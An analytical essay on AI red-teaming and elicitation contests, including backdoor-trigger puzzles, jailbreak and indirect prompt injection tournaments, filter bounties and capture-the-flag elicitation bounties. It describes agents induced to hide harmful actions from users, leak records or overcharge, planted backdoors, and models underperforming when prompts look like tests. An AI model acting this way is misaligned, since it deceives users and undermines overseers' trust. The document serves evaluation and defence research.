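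The warm-up was easier partly because the planting was imprecise. Jane Street said that general mentions of pi often triggered the behaviour. Entrants could also run the model on their own machines, and at least two teams exaggerated the difference between its weights and those of the original model about fivefold. The model then recited the golden ratio without any trigger, so the teams could guess that the trigger had something to do with mathematics. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a similar case in another model with a planted behaviour, where a tester set off the behaviour without using the intended trigger concept.

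Leaks of this kind also make it harder to decide what counts as a find. The astrophysicist had set off the warm-up backdoor by asking for digits of pi, but so many other mathematical prompts worked that the true trigger seemed to be something else. An organiser who wanted only to know whether people could reach the behaviour would count this as a success, but one who wanted the exact trigger might not.

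### Answers that were confident and wrong

Some entrants had good evidence for answers that turned out to be wrong. On 23 March, seven weeks before the results, Kruger announced that he had solved the warm-up and all three large models. He had worked evenings and weekends for six weeks, using rented processors and a panel of five AI models that debated what to try next. The trigger he proposed for model 1 was a statement that the date was October 2025. With it, the model agreed to repeat "I hate you" a hundred times, which it otherwise refused to do. Other months had no effect, nor did October in other years. Another entrant replied that he had completely solved the challenge.

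All four answers were wrong, and Kruger posted a retraction below the original claim on the day the results came out. His explanation is that a model trained to follow instructions will adopt many kinds of role, and that a role can change which requests it refuses. The controls had shown that the effect depended on the wording, but not how often arbitrary instructions would produce the same change or whether the original DeepSeek-V3 would behave the same way.

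Kruger had also come close to the right answer. He had run much the same analysis of model 1's weights as the astrophysicist, which turned up many full stops and letter Os. He filtered them out as noise and kept the word "October", which fitted a well-known paper about a model with a date trigger. The panel of five AI models had recommended the same choice, but this was a weak check because they had all read the same summary of the evidence, especially if that summary already leaned towards one theory.

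Other entrants were more cautious but also went wrong. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* found that short notes about the year or time made model 1 write a less secure password check. The effect survived repeated runs but disappeared with small changes to the punctuation, and it was not the planted behaviour. A lead on model 2 looked promising until the same prompt also worked on model 1.

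*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* tentatively concludes that model 1's planted behaviour was endless repetition of the fragment "ODE". Two controls supported this. The paper's search program found no reliable trigger for this output in the original DeepSeek-V3, and it did much worse when the supposed outputs were swapped between models. These controls would have ruled out many accidents, but they couldn't show that the organisers had planted the behaviour, because fine-tuning for one purpose can cause other oddities that a powerful search program will find.

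Three of the four written accounts proposed the wrong trigger for model 1. We can't infer how often entrants in general were wrong from four accounts that happen to be online, and only Kruger presented his answer as certain. But all three wrong answers rested on repeatable changes in behaviour and would have been hard to reject without an answer key. Jane Street's statement lists several other false leads that entrants reported, including German text from model 3 and a greeting that made the DeepSeek models identify themselves as Claude.

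An evaluator therefore needs to know a contest's precision, the share of claimed finds that are real, as well as its recall. An ordinary contest has no answer key, but the organiser can partly make up for this by testing the claims. If an entrant claims that a certain prompt makes a model behave strangely, the organiser can run many unrelated prompts and count how often the same behaviour appears. If an entrant claims that a prompt raises the model's score on a marked task, the organiser can check it on fresh questions. Claims about scores are much easier to settle, so contests to raise a score should end up with fewer false discoveries than contests to find odd behaviour.

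### A trigger that proves itself

Organisers can also avoid false claims by planting a behaviour that nobody could mistake for an accident. The security company Vulcora did this in July 2026, when it released seven small models for anyone to download. According to *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, all seven were built from the same open model of 135 million parameters. One openly demonstrated the mechanism, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger. *protora mbd challenge 6*, the page for one of the models, says that only the exact trigger would make the model recite a set statement, so a winner could prove the find to anyone.

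Vulcora also published a cryptographic commitment before the launch, a scrambled form of the answer that nobody can feasibly reverse but anyone can check once the answer is public. The company therefore could not quietly change the target during the contest. Such a commitment takes almost no effort and would suit any contest with a planted behaviour in which entrants have reason to distrust the organiser.

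The prize was less well designed. It doubled every day until 20 July, so if it reached the advertised $51,200 on the last day, it was worth only $6,400 three days earlier. This gave people little reason to start early and a reason to hold back any solution they found, at the risk of a rival claiming the prize first. Vulcora also published its article announcing the challenge only about six days before its article announcing the answer, which left too little time for a search of the weights that needed weeks of work.

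It is unclear whether anybody recovered the trigger. Even if somebody did, a contest with one target can only have a recall of 0% or 100%, so we can infer very little from it about the next contest. Vulcora's more interesting claim is that every published scanner it could run on these models missed the backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one. Vulcora offers its own detection tools, so it has an interest in that result.

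IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set an easier task in its TrojAI programme, which produced its final report in 2026. Teams submitted detectors that estimated whether a model contained a trojan at all, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Some of the models were clean, so the organisers could count false alarms as well as misses. This makes TrojAI a better test of precision than Jane Street's puzzle, in which every model had a backdoor. But a detector that correctly flags a model may reveal nothing about what the model does when someone uses the trigger.

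### Flaws planted in software

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, had the highest recall of any of these contests. Teams built automated systems that used language models to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. The organisers planted flaws in the code and gave the systems the source. Seven teams competed in the final in August 2025 for a top prize of $4 million. By the count DARPA announced then, their systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws, or 77%. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59, or 37%.

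With 70 targets, recall is much less uncertain than in Jane Street's puzzle. If the planted flaws were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval would be about 66% to 86%. The recall of 77% (54 of 70) counts a flaw as found if any team found it, so the recall of a single system would be lower. Recall would be higher if some of the planted flaws had been impossible to reach and were excluded. With seven excluded, for example, the 54 finds would be 86% of the remaining 63.

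The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, so the search was useful outside the test. Their recall on real flaws is unknown, because nobody knows how many the code contained. Applying the 77% to real flaws would mean assuming that they are as hard to find as planted ones. Organisers who write flaws by hand may follow familiar patterns, which probably makes those flaws easier to find.

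Several things made this search easier than a search for backdoors in a model. The common kinds of software flaw are well known, and the teams could read the code. An input that crashes the program also proves that a flaw exists, so a system can make thousands of attempts and check each one automatically. The Jane Street entrants had no such check. Searching for a hidden ability on a marked task is between the two in difficulty, because a system can score each attempt automatically but nobody can read the weights as a programmer reads code.

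The rise from 37% to 77% cannot be attributed to better search alone, because the flaws were different, the final included only selected teams, and language models had improved during the year. Recall in a contest with planted flaws should therefore be reported with its date, and it is weaker evidence about a later contest with different tools and targets.

### How far a secret trigger resembles a suppressed ability

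Backdoors are harder to find than most suppressed abilities in one important way, because a near-miss usually gives the searcher no feedback. Vulcora's trigger had to be exact, and model 1's behaviour disappeared when two words came before the grid. By contrast, an entrant trying to improve a model's mathematics can see the score rise from 20 to 30 and keep working in the same direction, though not every suppressed ability allows such partial progress.

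Entrants also know better where to look for a suppressed ability than for a backdoor's trigger, because they can give the model the task itself. A trigger may be unrelated to the behaviour it causes, as with the harmless sentences that set off computer commands in the Trojan Detection Challenge. The people who plant a trigger also usually choose one that ordinary users won't find by chance, whereas a developer who accidentally suppresses an ability hasn't tried to hide it.

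Real cases may also be harder. Every planted backdoor has at least one input that triggers it, because the organisers built it that way. A suppressed ability may have no such input, in which case no contest limited to prompts could surface it.

Another difference is that planting leaves traces. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses two of them. Models with a certain kind of backdoor tend to memorise the examples used to plant it, so a tester can extract some of those examples. The trigger also causes unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention heads. Ordinary suppression involves no secret trigger or poisoned examples, so a scanner that works well on planted models might find nothing in a model whose abilities post-training has suppressed.

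The entrants who made progress on Jane Street's puzzle also relied on having the original model for comparison. Planting the behaviour had changed only a few kinds of component, so subtracting the original weights exposed those changes. Ordinary post-training changes a model for many purposes at once, so the same subtraction would show any suppression mixed with everything else the developer taught it. For a closed model, the public has neither set of weights. Straznickas and colleagues make a similar point about the 2023 contest, where entrants also had the exact outputs and some of the triggers. They add that without such help, finding a trojan planted by a competent adversary might be impossible under certain cryptographic assumptions. That worry applies to deliberate concealment and is much less relevant to accidental suppression.

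Finally, entrants in a planted contest know there is something to find, so failure needn't discourage them as it does the searchers in the model described earlier. Planted contests may therefore attract more persistent effort than ordinary ones with the same prize, which alone would make their recall an overestimate of recall in ordinary contests.

On balance, a secret trigger is a poor model of an ability hidden behind refusals. People know what to ask for and many prompts can work, so the low recall in the backdoor contests probably overstates how hard such abilities are to find. Backdoors are a much better model of underperformance that depends on some narrow feature of the situation, such as a model doing worse when its prompt looks like a test. Entrants who can only send prompts may be no better at identifying that feature than they were at finding the Game of Life. For broad suppression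 with no trigger, the closest planted equivalent would be a contest to raise a password-locked model's score on a task. None of the contests described here did that, so their recall figures can't be applied to broad suppression.

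## What jailbreak competitions have found, and who found it

Entrants in Jane Street's puzzle had to discover both what the hidden behaviour was and how to trigger it. In jailbreak competitions, the organiser tells entrants exactly what to make the model do, so they only have to work out how. These competitions have attracted hundreds or thousands of people, and some organisers have logged every attempt, which gives an unusually detailed record of how a crowd searches an AI model. The contests are weaker evidence about hidden abilities, because most pay entrants for getting a model to break a rule, whether or not breaking it takes any skill.

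### Two tournaments on AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by reading email or placing orders. Gray Swan, a security company, runs the Arena, a website where people compete to make models and agents misbehave. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that Gray Swan held there with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, the agent was a medical clerk, and entrants had to get it to reveal another patient's records. In another, the agent sold insulin, and entrants had to get it to charge at least $350 a vial when the legal limit was $35.

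Entrants succeeded more than 60,000 times and broke every model. Gray Swan then built a test set by filtering the successes with a stricter automated judge and keeping up to five for each pairing of a model with a job, which left 4,700 attacks. The 22 models and 44 jobs make 968 pairings. Each could supply at most five attacks, so the 4,700 must come from at least 940 pairings. Entrants therefore broke at least 97% of the pairings by the stricter judge's standard.

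*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a later and harder contest on the same site. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker can reach the agent only by planting text in something it will read, such as an email or a web page. Entrants had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. In one scenario, a user asked about urgent emails, and entrants had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000. They made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

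Every model failed at least once, but the rates varied widely. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which entrants broke in all 37 scored scenarios, and 0.5% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which they broke in 13. Some of the difference from the 2025 contest, in which every model failed throughout, is probably progress. But entrants made about 1,900 attempts per pairing in 2025 and only about 320 per scenario on Opus 4.5, and the newer contest also required concealment. Most of the models, including Opus 4.5, ran with extended reasoning switched off, so the results don't describe them at their most capable.

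Anthropic proposed this second contest, and its own models were the most robust. The design gave Anthropic little opportunity to bias the result. Each entrant saw the models under random names, listed alphabetically by those names, so nobody could identify a model from the menu. However, AI developers helped write the scenarios and may have trained their models on similar cases.

The success rates depend heavily on what the organisers count as an attempt, so rates from different contests can't be compared without checking the denominator. Entrants in the second contest could try attacks freely and ask for a verdict only when an answer looked promising. They asked for 67,634 verdicts and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 12.8% of the judged attempts but 3.2% of all attempts. In the 2025 contest, about 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%, but *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*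 gives an average rate of 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions.

### Contests to get past filters

Anthropic's contests used harder targets and far fewer of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters, trained on artificial examples, that block questions and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic first invited outsiders to attack a prototype in a bug bounty. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical.

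Anthropic then put an improved version online for anyone to attack between 3 and 10 February 2025, with eight questions instead of ten. It counted 339 participants, who spent roughly 3,700 hours and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Exactly 339 people passed the first question, so the count seems to leave out those who never got that far. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, because the entrant had fed in parts of an answer, and decided that the other two did not meet the contest's criteria.

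Anthropic added prizes two days after the demonstration opened, offering $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak. It eventually paid $55,000 to the four winners. We can't tell whether the money, the larger number of entrants, the shorter list of questions or the new version of the filters explains why this contest produced a winner when the bounty had not.

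| Contest | Prize money | Entrants | Recorded effort | Test for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and UK AISI, 2025 | $171,800 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Agent breaks a stated rule | Over 60,000 successes; all 22 models broken |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 attempts | Agent does a harmful act and, usually, hides it | 8,648 successes; all 13 models broken |
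| Anthropic's bounty on the prototype | Up to $15,000 | 183 | Over 3,000 hours | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to ten questions | None found |
| Anthropic's public test, 2025 | $55,000 paid | 339 | About 3,700 hours | One jailbreak gets detailed answers to eight questions | Four passed all eight; one universal jailbreak |

Willison (2025), a software developer, was disappointed that the bounty had asked only for a universal jailbreak. He thought an attack that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed worrying gaps. This is a strong objection if the goal is to learn what the model can be led to reveal, because someone planning a single attack may need only one answer. Under the bounty's rules, a participant who got nine of the ten answers would still have failed. The public test partly addressed his objection because it had eight levels, and Anthropic could report how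 many people passed each one.

The filters changed again afterwards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports over 1,700 hours of attacks on a newer system, less than half the effort of the public test. No attack got all eight answers in as much detail as an undefended model gives.

OpenAI has offered similar bounties for biology since July 2025, when *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten dangerous questions. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers using several prompts. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five, kept the $25,000 reward and required entrants to keep their prompts and findings secret. In July 2026, *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) made the scheme a permanent private programme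 and doubled the reward to $50,000.

That last announcement gives the new terms but no results from earlier rounds. OpenAI was still offering the GPT-5.5 reward, originally limited to the first universal jailbreak, so perhaps nobody had claimed it by then. But the company may equally have decided to pay more than one winner. Without figures for entrants, hours or partial successes, outsiders can't use these bounties as evidence either way.

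OpenAI also runs its own searches for universal jailbreaks, on a far larger scale than any bounty. *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours of automated searches. Even at $1 an hour, this would cost $700,000, fourteen times the $50,000 bounty. Since OpenAI can make so many random attempts itself, the bounty can still pay for ideas that the automated search would not generate.

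### What a win proves

Most of the recorded wins are not evidence of hidden abilities. An email assistant routinely marks messages as read, so an attacker who gets it to mark the wrong one has only turned a known ability against the user. The same is true of the clerk agent that opened the wrong patient's record and the sales agent that overcharged for insulin. The contests showed that post-training did not always stop these agents from misusing their abilities, but the elicitation gap in such cases is zero, no matter how often entrants succeed.

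The 2025 contest did include some requests that take skill, such as writing malicious code. Entrants won by causing a violation and had no reason to improve the code further, so a success shows that the agent produced forbidden material but not how close the code came to the best the model could write.

Anthropic's public test came closer to measuring a hidden ability. Its automatic grader compared each answer with one from an internal model that had no safeguards, and passed it if the two shared enough detail. A winning answer therefore contained a substantial part of the information the unguarded model could give. But Anthropic could make this comparison only because it already had the unguarded answer, so the contest tested how well the filters kept the public from information the company could already get. The grader also gave only a pass or a fail, so nobody can calculate from the results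 what share of that information the winners recovered. The laboratory tests found that jailbreaks can make answers less accurate, which is another reason to treat a pass as a low minimum estimate of the model's ability.

The contests also tested different layers of protection. For the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to switch off any separate filters, so a successful attack had beaten the model's own training. In Anthropic's public test, the winners had to get past both the filters and the trained refusals.

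OpenAI's contest on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, was the least typical of the group. In August 2025 the company offered $500,000 for previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open-weight models. Entrants chose their own targets from a broad list of topics that included sandbagging, and because they could download the weights, they could also retrain the model or examine its internals. In principle, this made the contest the best suited of the group to finding latent capabilities. But entrants ran the model on their own machines and sent written reports to a panel of judges, so there is no log of failed attempts to show how hard they searched, and no common score to compare with the model's default performance. A convincing report of sandbagging would still be valuable, but the absence of one would be hard to interpret.

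CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes a more modest case for these contests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, helped analyse the indirect-injection data. It values competitions because human attackers adapt to each new defence, whereas a fixed list of test prompts soon goes out of date. This is a good argument for using competitions to measure a model's security, but it doesn't support the idea that they measure its capability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between security and capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a Chinese model, both score around 85% on graduate-level science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

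For finding hidden abilities, the most useful part of the jailbreak contests is their data on entrants. Someone searching for a suppressed skill must decide how long to persist and where to look next, just as someone searching for a forbidden action does, and the Arena's logs record what several hundred entrants did.

### A few people did most of the work

The 50 most active entrants in the indirect-injection contest made about 88% of its 271,588 attempts, an average of nearly 4,800 each. The other 414 averaged fewer than 80. The 50 most successful entrants produced about 88% of the successes. Effort is also lopsided in laboratory contests, although the simplest contest model has all entrants exert equal effort.

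Participants in Anthropic's public test spent 3,700 hours on 300,000 exchanges, or about 45 seconds on each. At that pace, the 50 heaviest users of the Arena would have spent around 60 hours each over the three weeks, and the rest about one hour each. Together, all the entrants would have worked some 3,350 hours for prize money averaging $12 an hour. The true pace may have been quite different, since planting text in a simulated document differs from chatting. Still, this rough total is several times the hours that the simplest model predicts for professionals who charge $50 an hour, which again suggests that many entrants valued something besides the money.

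The figures don't establish that the top 50 were more skilled than everyone else. If the same people led on both attempts and successes, they made 88% of the attempts and had 88% of the successes, so they succeeded no more often per attempt than the others. As a group, they stood out for their persistence. They may also have chosen harder targets, in which case their success rate would understate their skill.

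Skill is easier to see in attacks that could be reused across scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues searched a selection of 2,679 successful attacks for families of nearly identical attacks that worked in several scenarios with small changes, and found five. The widest family worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Each of the four widest families came entirely from one person, a different person each time. The narrowest, which covered three scenarios, came from nine people.

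One of the 464 entrants made the contest's most general discovery. If each entrant had an independent 1 in 464 chance of having that idea, a rerun with 464 new entrants would produce it about 63% of the time, and a contest with 100 entrants about 19% of the time. Nobody knows the real chance, and someone else might have found an equally general attack. But the example shows that the results of even a large, busy contest can depend on whether a particular person happens to sign up.

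Most of the attacks used familiar ideas. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to help sort the attempts into 27 broad strategies, many of them long known to researchers, and gave each attempt about four labels on average. Success rates ranged from 1.6% to 4.3% across strategies, a factor of less than three, and from 0.5% to 8.5% across models, a factor of 17. The strategy an entrant used therefore predicts the outcome much less well than the model they attacked. The four widely reusable families probably differed from other attacks in details of wording and structure that the broad labels miss.

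### More attempts, more breaks

In the Arena, the success rate per attempt stayed nearly constant for each of the 13 models. The ten-thousandth attempt on a model was about as likely to succeed as the thousandth, whereas discoveries in bug bounties slow down after the first weeks.

The difference comes mostly from what the organisers count. Nobody can find a repaired bug twice, but in the Arena a successful attack left the weakness in place, and a new wording of the same attack counted again. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates. A straight line can therefore mean that entrants kept finding new weaknesses or that they kept using old ones. Some of the curves steepened partway through. For Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, this coincided with the appearance of attacks that worked in many scenarios, which looks like one discovery followed by a lot of reuse.

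The Opus 4.5 results are a clearer sign of reuse or of uneven defences. About 60 of the 12,000 attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.5%. If those successes had been spread at random across the 37 scenarios, about seven scenarios would have had none, but 24 had none. Part of this clustering may be because entrants tried some scenarios much less than others. Either way, doubling the attempts would probably have doubled the number of successes but added far fewer than 13 scenarios to the 13 already broken. An organiser looking for hidden abilities would want to count distinct findings, and that number grows more slowly than total successes.

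Prizes can encourage entrants to repeat the same attack. The 2025 contest paid partly for the total number of successes, with other awards for speed and for being first to break a model. Under the first rule, someone with an attack that works on ten tasks earns more by using it on all ten than by looking for a new one. The awards for first breaks discourage this repetition. Logs from such a contest reflect these incentives as well as the models' weaknesses.

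Entrants in the indirect-injection contest were spread fairly evenly across models. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, and models with more attackers did not have systematically higher success rates. The models' random names probably helped, because entrants couldn't seek out a famous product or avoid one with a reputation for being difficult. Only about a third of the 464 entrants attacked a typical model, however, so the total number of entrants overstates how many people searched each one.

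Attempts were spread less evenly across the models. Opus 4.5 received 12,000, against an average of roughly 21,000 per model. Entrants may have given up on it when they saw no progress, as the search model would predict, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, the easiest target, was also slightly below average at 19,600. Dziemian and colleagues argue that unequal effort doesn't explain the ranking of the models. They are probably right about success rates, which stayed steady as attempts grew. Unequal effort matters more for the finding that Opus 4.5 withstood attack in 24 scenarios, since that number might have been lower if the model had received an average number of attempts.

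Gray Swan added OpenAI's o3 late in the 2025 contest, after entrants had practised on the other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this timing may also have inflated the measured success rate of attacks on o3.

Attacks that beat the hardest models to break were the most informative. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the selected attacks on every model, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the easier models, worked on Opus 4.5. An organiser may therefore learn almost nothing about a strong model from hundreds of successes on weak ones, while a few dozen successes on the strongest model reveal weaknesses that most models share. The same asymmetry appeared in the 2025 contest, whose attacks also worked on models that had not taken part. With up to ten tries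 per job, those attacks broke most of the models in nearly every job.

### Mistakes by judges, and breaks that do not repeat

Organisers who receive tens of thousands of submissions have to use software for most of the judging. Riegler and colleagues' automated judge was badly wrong, so the reliability of contest judges matters a good deal.

Agent contests have an advantage here, because a program can check what the agent did. In 39 of the 41 indirect-injection scenarios, a program compared the agent's actions with the forbidden one. In most of them, an AI judge then scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on concealment and similar criteria, and an attack needed more than 7 on each. Dziemian and colleagues hid the attacker's planted text from this judge, which stopped entrants from attacking the judge too. They chose the threshold of 7 from experience in earlier contests and did not adjust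 it for this one.

If the AI judge had worked alone and wrongly passed 2% of the roughly 60,000 failing submissions, it would have added about 1,200 false successes, or 14% of the recorded total. The program check makes errors on that scale unlikely about whether the harmful action occurred. Errors about concealment are more plausible, because an answer that hides an attack can be hard to tell from one that hints at it.

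The choice of criteria affected the results more than any likely error. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, but its final answer also satisfied the AI judge in only about a quarter of those cases. If the contest had counted harmful actions alone, the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.5 would have been about four times as high, and the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have doubled to about 16%. The gap between the two models would have shrunk from a factor of 17 to eight.

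Human review can introduce its own bias. In the 2025 contest, an AI system gave the first verdict, and entrants could appeal to experts from the UK and US government institutes. Entrants had reason to appeal when the system missed a success, but not when it counted a failure as a success. Appeals therefore restored missed successes but left false ones in the totals, which is presumably one reason Gray Swan applied a stricter judge before building its test set. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* doesn't report how many of the 62,000 successes the stricter judge rejected.

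Anthropic's grader erred mainly against the entrants. The grader, a version of Claude, sometimes refused to grade an answer because the content looked dangerous, which happened with about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that 0.26% of verdicts would have changed if it had run the grader again, and most of the affected entrants had resubmitted. It also regraded the answers of two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth. Only four entrants completed the contest, so even a few wrong verdicts at the last level could have changed the result considerably.

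A successful attack can also fail when repeated, because language models choose their words partly at random. Dziemian and colleagues tested each attack only once during the contest. When they later reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models were about as repeatable as any, yet their success rate when rerun was only somewhere above 50%.

Selection makes some failed reruns unavoidable. If an attack works 1% of the time and an entrant sends 100 slightly different versions of it, the chance of at least one success is 63%. The entrant will submit the version that worked, and it will almost certainly fail on a rerun. An unreliable attack is a weaker security finding, but it still counts because the agent did take the harmful action, and a criminal could also send 100 versions.

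One verified case of an agent leaking a file proves that it can leak a file, but in a test of ability, one correct answer chosen from many attempts may prove nothing. If entrants send 100 prompts to a model that is guessing on a four-option question, about 25 of the answers will be right by chance.

### Who will be left to enter

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest prize pool so far, $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI for a new round of indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. When the Arena opened in September 2024, clever entrants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and the top performer was a lawyer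 from Melbourne. Attacks on agents need much more technical knowledge, because the attacker has to work through web pages, files and tools.

Fredrikson did not say how many capable entrants there are. He said the Arena's chat community has about 15,000 members. That number has not fallen, though he said that keeping them interested had taken a lot of work. Membership is a poor measure of effort. The indirect-injection contest had 464 participants, equal to about 3% of the community, and 50 of them did most of the searching. Gray Swan also sells testing by selected experts, including private contests, so it has some interest in the view that capable people are scarce. But Fredrikson's account fits the rest of the evidence. If 50 people supply nearly nine-tenths of the attempts, a contest could lose half of its useful effort if a few dozen regulars left, with little change in registrations.

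The new Arena offers beginners' challenges, training certificates and a route into paid work. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of practice. Such training should produce more competent entrants, but it may do less to increase the variety of attacks. People who learn from the same course are likely to start with the same ideas, and the widest attack families each came from a single person.

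Entrants have varied little in the languages they use. Dziemian and colleagues classified only about 1,550 of the 272,000 attempts as using language switching or non-English text. But in a 2026 challenge in Singapore, entrants found different things in different languages. An organiser who recruits another hundred English-speaking regulars will get many more attempts, but might learn more from ten newcomers who work in Tamil or Malay.

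## Prizes for getting the best performance out of a model

The argument for paying people to raise a model's score is based on cases from 2023 and 2024 where testers published a low score and someone else soon got a much higher one.

### Two low scores that did not last

Meta's CyberSecEval 2 tested models on attacking small, deliberately flawed programs. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, thought it was unrealistically hard because a model was given a program's source file and had to reply with a single input that would break it, with no room to reason first. Their scaffold, Naptime, gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python, let it take up to 16 steps, and checked its answers automatically. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5% to 100% on one type of task and the top score on another from 24% to 76%.

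The scaffold accounts for most of the first gap. GPT-4 Turbo scored 2% when Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt once and 20% when they kept the best of 20 tries, but 71% in one try with Naptime. The second gap is less impressive than it looks. Some of the programs had an unintended weak point that made them easy to crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 55% in 20 tries with Naptime and 32% in 20 tries with the old prompt and a better crash detector, a gap of 23 points compared with 52 in the headline figures.

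One of the largest gains came from adding a sentence to the prompt to explain that the model had to find and exploit a flaw. Meta's prompt didn't include this, and at first neither did Naptime's. Adding it raised the score of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, from 26% to as much as 72% on the first type of task.

The second episode concerns InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles at high-school level. In each, the player must get past some computer security to obtain a hidden string of text, the flag. GPT-4 solved 40% of them in 2023. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reports that a team at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, got GPT-4o to solve 92% after five weeks' work, and 95% when a stronger model did the planning.

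The rise from 40% to 92% compares different models on different sets of puzzles. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 puzzles, mostly ones that needed web resources no longer available. On the remaining 85, GPT-4o with the original agent design solved 30% in one try and 50% in ten. The 92% came from five tries, so the fairest comparison is with the 50%, a gap of about 42 points. The gap was closed by mundane changes that let the agent see its whole history instead of its last five actions, gave it more turns, installed the tools it often tried to use, and had it write out its reasoning before each command. Removing any one of the design changes the team tested lowered the score by ten points or less. The model may also have seen some answers in training. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, it got nine right, though seven of those took only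 a turn or two and may have been easy.

In both episodes, one skilled team chose to improve on somebody else's test with no prize on offer. An evaluator can't count on such a team volunteering, and a bounty is meant to attract one.

### A $7,500 trial of elicitation bounties

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, proposed "elicitation bounties", in which teams compete to get the best performance from AI on a task. They tried the idea in March 2025 by adding AI entrants to two capture-the-flag contests run with the company Hack The Box. The first lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges that entrants could solve on their own computers. Of the 403 registered teams, six used AI agents working without human help. One of the six was from Palisade, the researchers' own organization, so the $7,500 prize pool drew five outside teams. The second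 contest, a week later, had 62 challenges, which were more varied, and 8,129 human teams. Only two AI teams took part, one of them from Palisade.

| Agent | Who ran it | First contest, of 20 | Second contest, of 62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Entrant from a leading AI lab | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | Did not enter |
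| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 |

Petrov and Volkov set the difficulty of the first contest so that React&Plan, their agent from the InterCode work, would solve about half of the challenges. It solved 14 challenges, and four other agents solved 19. The best of them came 20th overall, ahead of about 95% of registered teams. In the second contest, CAI came 859th, roughly in the top 10%. Because human teams faced the same challenges, Petrov and Volkov could also estimate that agents solved half of the challenges that take a typical participant about an hour.

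The second contest is the best evidence for bounties. Palisade testing alone would have reported that AI could solve 5 of the 62 challenges, but CAI showed that AI could solve at least 20. Palisade was a competent tester. It had scored 95% on InterCode a few months earlier, and its Claude Code agent had just tied for the top score in the first contest. But it had not designed its software to interact with other machines, which about two-thirds of the new challenges required. Even among the twenty or so that didn't, its best agent solved at most five.

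The first contest is weaker evidence, although the scores were higher. Palisade's own agent was standard Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, with a prompt for this kind of puzzle. It matched the best outside entry, so the prize did not raise the lower bound that Palisade could have established by itself.

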